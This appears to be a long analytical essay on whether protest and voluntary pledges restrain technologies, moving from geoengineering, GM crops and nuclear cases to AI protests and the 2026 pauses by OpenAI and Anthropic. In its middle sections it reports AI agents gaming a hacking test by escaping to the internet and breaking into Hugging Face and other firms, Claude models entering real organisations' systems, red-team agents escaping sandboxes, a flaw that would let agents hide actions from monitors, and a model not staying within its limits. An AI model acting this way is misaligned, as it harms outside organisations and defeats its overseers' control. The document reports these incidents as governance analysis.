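| Outcome | Rise in probability due to protest | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test | 30–60 | The test still needed a committee's approval |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 | A dispute about a patent |
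| European halt on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Mad cow disease, and little benefit to shoppers |
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 | Scientific advice |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011–23 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40 | His own dislike of nuclear weapons |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15 | New Soviet leaders |
| Domestic bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 | New evidence about the ozone layer |
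| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 | Profitable substitutes |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament | 5–15 | American diplomacy and money |
| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons | 1–15 | Cost and doubtful military value |

Harrison first defined the effect of protest as 100 per cent minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without protest. A reader pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain once people had protested, just because it happened. A coin that lands heads still had only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Harrison agreed and redefined the effect as the probability of the outcome with protest minus its probability without protest.

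Suppose a project had a 40 per cent chance of cancellation without protest and a 70 per cent chance with it. The effect is 30 percentage points under the corrected definition but 60 under the original one. The reader warned that Harrison's numbers were therefore too high by an unknown amount. Harrison replied that he had made some edits, but did not say whether he had re-estimated the numbers.

Neither definition gives the chance that a cancelled project would have gone ahead without protest. Of 100 projects like these that face protests, 70 are cancelled. If protest never prevents a cancellation, 40 of those 70 would have been cancelled anyway, and the other 30 would have gone ahead. An estimate of 30 points can therefore mean that protesters deserve the credit for 43 per cent of these cancellations.

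All these figures are one person's informed guesses, and nobody can check them against what would have happened in Germany without the protests. Harrison also chose cases in which people had restrained the technology, so his estimates don't show how likely a new campaign is to succeed. Estimating that would also require a list of similar campaigns that failed. One reader suspected that some successes are missing too, because, as Maas had argued, abandoned technologies later look unworkable. Harrison's cases are more useful against the claim that protest never matters when companies or governments want a technology, since a few well-documented exceptions would refute it.

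### Two cancelled geoengineering tests

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they scattered sunlight. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory that led the project, planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021. The flight would have tested the balloon's steering and communications without carrying particles. The group had turned to Sweden after an American balloon company cancelled an earlier agreement. The group promised not to fly unless an independent advisory committee approved.

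Nobody had consulted the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the region. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), they learned of the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which belonged to Hands Off Mother Earth, an existing campaign against geoengineering. In late February 2021, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental organisations wrote to the advisory committee. They objected that the technology risked "catastrophic consequences" and that neither the Sámi nor Swedish society had been consulted, according to the Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*.

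About a month later, the committee recommended suspending the flight, and the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard jointly decided not to go ahead. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported the decision on 1 April. Harrison dates the letter to February 2022, which would put it after the cancellation it is supposed to have caused, but Saami Council's *Petition* confirms that the letter came first. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends on how soon the decision followed the letter.

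The committee's reasoning is better evidence than the timing. The committee wanted public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people, which the letter had said was missing. But it had not yet approved the flight and might have delayed it anyway. The Sámi may have objected partly to how Harvard had treated them. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts SCoPEx with a cloud-brightening experiment over the Great Barrier Reef, in which researchers sought the consent of the local Indigenous organisation and went ahead with one of its observers taking part.

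It is less clear that protest ended the whole project. In June 2021, more than 30 Indigenous organisations asked Harvard to shut it down, while one of its leaders, David Keith, was considering moving the flight to the United States, according to The Harvard Crimson. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. Frank Keutsch, the lead scientist, told reporters it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues" (Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*). ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation that had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, called the closure a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. Protest probably stopped the Swedish flight, and the long delay that followed may have contributed to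 the project's end. But Keutsch didn't give opposition as his reason, and Harvard continues to study solar geoengineering.

Talati, who co-chaired the SCoPEx advisory committee, thought it had started too late (*Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, 2024). Harvard had set it up after the experiment was under way, with a domestic test in mind. An earlier start might have let the researchers consult the Sámi before anyone organised against the experiment.

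*Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who shared Kurzweil's worry that a halt leaves the field to irresponsible people. The worry has some support. Campaigners could stop Harvard's flight because Harvard had announced it, but by Harrison's own account, an independent researcher in Britain secretly ran small stratospheric tests in October 2021 and September 2022 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

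A British project called SPICE planned the second test, which SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* describes as pumping water up a kilometre-long hose hung from a balloon. The researchers announced the test in September 2011 and postponed it on the 26th of that month. ETC Group published an open letter against it later that day, too late to have caused the postponement, but the researchers had expected such opposition and it influenced them. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in 2012. He cited the lack of international rules for such research and a patent application that two team members had made before the project began. In Scientific American's *Canceled*, he recalled that news of the application had caused many members "significant discomfort". Harrison reasonably gives protest less credit for stopping this test than for stopping SCoPEx.

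### The European halt on modified crops

Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching GM crops and surveyed six historians who had studied them. He thought GM crops were a particularly useful comparison for AI because powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had shown that they were dangerous. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999.

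Campaigners had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s, but few Europeans had heard of it. In March 1996, the first GM crops arrived in Europe just as the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Newspapers wrote much more about GM crops, and more critically, though neither event had anything to do with GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

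In 1997, several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets had followed by spring 1999. Some activists destroyed crops in the field, often at night and without publicity, to make trials more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

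In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM products, which was enough to block them across the European Union. Harrison dates this unofficial moratorium to 1999–2002, though the next approval didn't come until 2004. By 2018, European farmers were growing GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Mad cow disease might have hurt GM crops even without a campaign, because it gave people a reason to distrust officials who told them their food was safe. Shoppers also had little to lose by rejecting the crops, which made food only slightly cheaper. Harrison notes that the national bans began before the supermarkets acted, so the consumer campaign reinforced an existing trend. But supermarkets couldn't have known from public distrust alone what to remove from their shelves. Campaigners turned general unease about food into specific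 demands on shops and ministers.

European campaigners also needed to win in only some countries, because national governments could set their own rules. In France and Germany, Green parties were part of the governing coalitions. American campaigners faced a single federal system that was much friendlier to the companies.

European governments stopped their farmers from growing GM crops, but Europe kept importing them, as a reader told Harrison, and feeding them to livestock. Companies continued to develop the crops elsewhere. Like the Ottoman delay in printing, this partial halt is a poor model for a halt on dangerous AI, which would have to hold everywhere.

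### Organisations that were ready

The activist Bill Moyer used the term "trigger event" for a highly publicised, shocking incident that vividly reveals a social problem. A warning shot can be a trigger event, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was in 1979, but a trigger event need not harm anyone. The publicity about Dolly the cloned sheep, who was harmless, helped the campaign against GM food because organisations had spent a decade preparing their arguments and were ready to use it.

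Germany's nuclear exit followed a similar course after a real disaster. The German Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s. As part of a coalition government from 1998 to 2005, they secured a slow phase-out of nuclear power. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the reactors, a change expected to earn energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, huge crowds protested, and the Greens threatened to take votes from Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel announced a moratorium and appointed an ethics commission, which recommended closing every reactor. Germany shut the last ones in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices and led Belgium to delay its own exit.

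Harrison's estimate of 10 to 30 points depends on which protests it covers. The 2011 demonstrations may have added little to the shock of Fukushima. But France kept its reactors after the same accident, and without the earlier protests Merkel would have had no Green party to fear.

The opposition to SCoPEx had the same advantage on a smaller scale, since an existing network alerted the Sámi months before the flight. These examples make a plausible case for organising early, but they are all successes, so they exclude any group that prepared for a trigger event that never came.

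Harrison also cites a survey of 120 experts on protest. About two-thirds thought that public opinion and a sympathetic government were each at least quite important to a movement's success. He is inconsistent about which organisational feature the experts ranked highest, naming the strategic use of non-violent disruption in one passage and the ability to grow quickly after a trigger event in another.

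### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Harrison himself objected that universities, which ran both geoengineering tests, are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have invested billions. He suggested that the best time to protest against AI might have been the 2010s, when he thought universities still dominated the research. But campaigners had also won against companies over GM crops and German reactors.

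One reader replied that none of those companies had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison answered that a company's capacity to lobby differs from what it spends. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and in 2023 he doubted that AI companies were spending at that level. His comparison is now out of date. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a network of political groups supporting pro-AI candidates launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, though this is campaign money rather than lobbying.

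Consumer pressure is also harder to apply to AI. A supermarket that removed GM ingredients lost very little, and its customers could easily find substitutes. Harrison thought a boycott was unlikely to stop AI development, because companies offered many models free, sold them for a wide range of uses and were willing to lose money for years. Their willingness to lose money becomes less of an obstacle to a boycott as they come to depend on paying customers. He was more hopeful about smaller concessions. In 2018, after 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, Google said it would not renew a contract to analyse drone video for the American military. But it continued to develop the technology, and the pressure came from employees it needed to keep.

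Another objection is that governments care more about AI than they did about most of these technologies. In response, Harrison pointed to Sweden and Kazakhstan. By the late 1950s, Sweden could build nuclear weapons, and most Swedes wanted it to. Groups such as the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs helped opposition grow in the 1960s, until going ahead would have split the governing Social Democrats. Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968. In Kazakhstan, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a movement that forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The test site closed in 1991.

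Harrison also argued that public pressure had moved Reagan despite the reluctance of his security advisers. The nuclear freeze campaign, which called for a halt to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, collected millions of signatures and won referendums in nine states. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating the protesters, but later told them "I'm with you".

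These cases show that voters can influence decisions about national security, but they are weaker evidence that protest can make a government give up something it badly wants. Swedish leaders already doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and feared it might draw them into a war. In Kazakhstan, closing a test site was a different decision from giving up the weapons the country inherited in 1991. Its president wavered over giving them up in 1992, and American money and technical help were a large part of why he did. Harrison himself gives protest no more than 15 points for Sweden, Kazakhstan or the superpower treaties, but at least 30 for SCoPEx and GM crops, which had little military importance. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that AI might be more strategically important than his examples.

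A protest movement can also win the wrong rule. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are safe, as Harrison acknowledged, so Europe's halt probably did more harm than good. Germany closed its reactors while still burning coal, the deadlier fuel. One reader wanted governments to permit most AI and reliably prevent the few systems that could kill everyone. He feared that politicians trying to calm the public would do neither.

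Harrison replied that he was studying whether protests work, and that people can learn tactics from a movement whose aims were mistaken. He also asked why, if politicians can tell experts from loud activists, they had regulated GM crops and nuclear power so badly. That question is a good answer to anyone who thinks politicians will ignore activists, but it makes the reader's fear more reasonable. So does Harrison's advice that AI protesters talk less about the probability of extinction and more about the injustice of a few executives risking everyone's lives. He may be right that anger brings out more people, but people angry with technology companies may be satisfied by a rule on copyright or jobs that leaves the most dangerous research untouched.

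### Protest against AI companies

The first public protests about catastrophic risks from AI took place in 2023, and the groups involved included PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on the most powerful models. The BBC and *Time* covered a small protest that May, held when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at University College London. Harrison took this as a sign that small protests can attract attention, as small protests against GM crops had. He thought the main obstacle was that hardly any politicians supported a pause, and concluded that protesters were more likely to change what the public considered reasonable than to win a halt soon.

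Some activists later became more confrontational. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI, targeting companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a one-day protest was too easy for a company to ignore. He thought the attention he received showed that the public was already sympathetic, but attention falls far short of changing what a company builds.

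A 2025 report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that most advocacy on AI had relied on experts and insiders and had little connection with the public. It argued that social movements might be well suited to a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Its co-author Cathy Rogers thought AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement, whose many groups use different tactics but share the aim of limiting warming. People worried about AI have no common aim. Hollywood writers want to protect their jobs, residents want to keep a data centre out of their town, and PauseAI wants to stop the next generation of models.

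The writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 against building a mass movement. He expected simplistic slogans to dominate it and confuse the policy debate, and thought that protesters who looked like cranks would damage the reputation of more moderate organisations. Rogers thought such critics underestimated the public. She agreed that a radical minority can hurt a movement, especially if it turns to violence, but said it can also help. Her organisation studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. It found that the public disliked the tactic but that the roadblocks drew much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

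The danger of violence became more immediate in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. Stop AI, to which the activist reportedly belonged, condemned violence, as did PauseAI.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which also faced an industry deeply embedded in the economy. British abolitionists formed their national committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade 20 years later, in 1807. Many AI protesters expect the systems they fear to arrive in much less time than that.

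## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Protesters, researchers and later the AI companies' own employees asked the companies to slow down. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the two leading companies had done the same. Both companies also stopped some of their own work that year. These episodes are few and recent, but they concern frontier AI itself, so their lessons do not depend on analogies with crossbows or reactors.

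### Calls from outside the industry

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

No leading developer paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) counted more than 30,000 signatures and listed developments since the letter, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings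 at the White House. The letter may have contributed to these, but the European law was already in draft, and ChatGPT had caught politicians' attention months earlier. A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described the race between developers as "out-of-control and unregulated".

OpenAI could have agreed to part of the request with little change to its plans, since Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. It still did not promise to pause, so it may have objected to the commitment more than to the delay.

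In its FAQ about the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute cited the scientists' halt before the Asilomar conference as a precedent. Those scientists halted their own experiments, but few of the letter's signers had a large training run to stop. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

In October 2025 the institute organised a second, shorter statement. It called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Nobody had yet built superintelligence, so a company could have signed without cancelling a product, but again no leading developer agreed.

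### Calls from inside the industry

Calls from inside the industry to slow AI increased in 2026. Anthropic's June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, discussed the possibility that AI systems would soon design their own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interpreted the report as a call for the main laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

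The next month, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in a closed environment. Trying to score higher on the test, the agents escaped to the open internet and broke into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

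On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement had over 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

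Both companies endorsed the statement within hours, but endorsing it did not require them to stop anything. OpenAI's endorsement, which the newsletter writer thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind about speed because AI was now doing much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

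His plan had three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was proposing restraint in the broadest sense, but not relinquishment.

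OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. But by December, thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy among rival states.

### A pledge to pause, and its removal

Anthropic had once gone further, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

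Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while its rivals carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. A developer in the two-player game reasons this way when it expects its rival to race.

Anthropic's removal of its pledge is the clearest evidence in this period about voluntary promises. The company worried publicly about AI risk and made a promise in advance, then withdrew it as competition grew and its models improved. Nobody can tell whether the pledge would have forced Anthropic to stop in the summer of 2026, because the company judged for itself whether its safety measures were adequate.

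### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored more limited access, then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release.

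OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave a second reason for slowing down. OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI therefore kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

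The hold on the large run ended on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. A few small experimental runs were still on hold.

OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. But it stopped only long enough to repair its security, then resumed the same work without giving up Astra or any other model.

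OpenAI began restricting its models immediately after the attack, about two weeks before the employees' letter, and Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training. The attack is therefore enough to explain the first steps, although some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter, according to Fortune (2026). The letter may have made it easier to announce or extend a pause.

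### Whether Anthropic followed

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's August pause as a split with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing work too. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

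Anthropic was responding to three accidents of its own, disclosed in July, in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during tests. The two companies therefore paused at about the same time, but neither followed the other and they had no agreement. The episode also shows how little outsiders can see, since for part of August well-informed reporters thought only one company was slowing down.

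### The September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the first and covered training, testing and internal use of the company's most capable models.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think the pause was still in force.

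The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported on an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

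In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. This is the closest any company came to abandoning a finished frontier model. But by late November OpenAI had released the model's successor, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

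### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. No accident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Amodei thought six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

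Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists other measures. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

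Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The delay affects one stage of the work, while Anthropic's other research continues.

The 14-day wait looked more useful in his model because it would interrupt the process by which each AI helps build the next. He assumed that developers would keep to a waiting period throughout the coming rapid progress.

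| Measure | Delay to AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These numbers are medians from a speculative model, and Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so the exact values deserve little weight. The comparison between the measures is more believable because it depends mainly on whether the company's fastest source of progress continues.

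Other critics doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin. The company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

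Some of this suspicion is probably excessive. The same critic found that Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. A false statement to investors would have carried legal risk, so he accepted that the company had postponed something. Moving 100 people to other work is also hard to fake for long. But outsiders can't tell how much the delay will set back the next model.

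A longer period of restraint earlier in the year attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The company could still use the model itself during the delay.

### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over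 its own future.

That sentence is closer to relinquishment than anything a leading developer had promised in 2023. But it depends on who decides whether humanity would lose control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He Jiankui's experiments on embryos showed that a condition is weak when the person who wants to proceed can judge whether it has been met.

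Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is an objection to pausing unilaterally, so thezvi wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant developer. Without an answer, it is unclear how much of his opposition would remain if developers could coordinate a pause.

### What governments did

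Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 there was no formal agreement to slow AI development. The White House was planning to examine frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body that would test models from every company. Either measure could delay a model's release, but a company could still train the model and use it internally.

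OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, and an official stressed that the company had done so voluntarily. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later, on 29 September, he and several of the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how quickly anyone may develop AI.

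The United States and China also agreed that September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. This is less than the third step of Amodei's plan, but regular reports of accidents could help by correcting any mistaken belief that the other side is unconcerned about the danger. Neither country had agreed to slow down, however.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted laws that would let regulators block dangerous training as well as dangerous products. He argued that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. But no American law yet required developers to pause.

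### Why the companies stopped, and for how long

| Company | What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Three incidents with its own models | Several weeks for the training |
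| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A model that reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November |

Four of the five halts followed an accident or a worrying test result at the company that stopped. All five were partial, and the four that had ended by December lasted weeks at most. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a more ambitious scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, and other developers, once notified, stop related work too. In 2026 companies paused and later resumed, but there is no sign that any of them stopped because of a warning about a rival's model. Amodei had urged every company to act as if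 the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but each held back alone, which neither should have done in a pure one. The most likely explanation is that the pauses were partly in each company's own interest. Agents that break into other businesses expose their developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so a company has reason to repair its security whatever its rivals do. This fits Grace's argument that people have little reason to build something they expect to harm them. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop if most of the danger fell on other people.

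The pauses were also too short to test how companies behave when they start to fall behind. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up at most a quarter of that, and the largest Chinese developers could not have overtaken Anthropic while it waited. A halt of several years would leave a company behind unless its rivals also stopped, and no company has tried one. No government has imposed a binding halt, so no one has had an opportunity to cheat on one.

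Five halts by two companies in about five months can't establish how often AI developers hold back. Three of them followed the same summer of accidents, so those three are hardly independent. The companies also chose which halts to disclose, so there may have been others. Some companies carried on. Google, for example, released a well-received new model, Gemini Neon, in November.

These pauses do disprove the strongest form of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Two companies with enormous sums at stake stopped valuable work, and both acknowledged that they had lost ground by slowing down. A harder test may come in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if it hasn't met its safety standard by then, and its shareholders will be able to see what competitors have released in the meantime.

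## How frontier AI compares with technologies that were restrained

The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A halt of several years would have to bind every developer, including those that wanted to continue. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions that made restraint easier in the past.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI | Prospects for a halt |
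|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few companies made most CFCs | A few companies train the leading models, on chips from very few factories | Good |
| Visible facilities | Spies could count battleships | Large data centres are easy to find, but small ones are not | Good for now |
| Separable uses | By 1971 Soviet missiles looked different from space rockets | The same chips train new models and run old ones | Poor |
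| Substitutes | Refrigerators worked with other chemicals | Existing models could stay in use, but nothing replaces a more capable one | Mixed |
| No early profit | Nobody could sell mirror bacteria | Companies sell each generation of models | Poor |
| Public aversion | European shoppers distrusted GM food | Many Americans and Britons seem to favour limits | Mixed |
| Verifiability | Scientists could measure CFCs in the air | Inspectors could count chips, but research is harder to check | Mixed |
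| Tolerance of some cheating | The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's bomb | One violation might be enough for a global disaster | Very poor |

These ratings are rough, and the conditions don't matter equally. The last one could outweigh all the others.

### Chips, data centres and published models

Frontier AI depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wanted to stop AI chip production would have to watch only a handful of factories. China is developing its own supply chain, but plants that can make frontier chips are still too large and complex to hide.

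The data centres are also conspicuous. A facility with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts. Companies are now planning sites that would draw a hundred times as much, or about a gigawatt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for these sites.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI development, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of large data centres shows the location of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

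Developers have also published the weights of many capable models, and anyone can copy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that no agreement could now stop people from using these models. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could destroy their stockpiles, but a halt on AI could only prevent people from making stronger models or greatly modifying the ones they have.

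### Profits along the way

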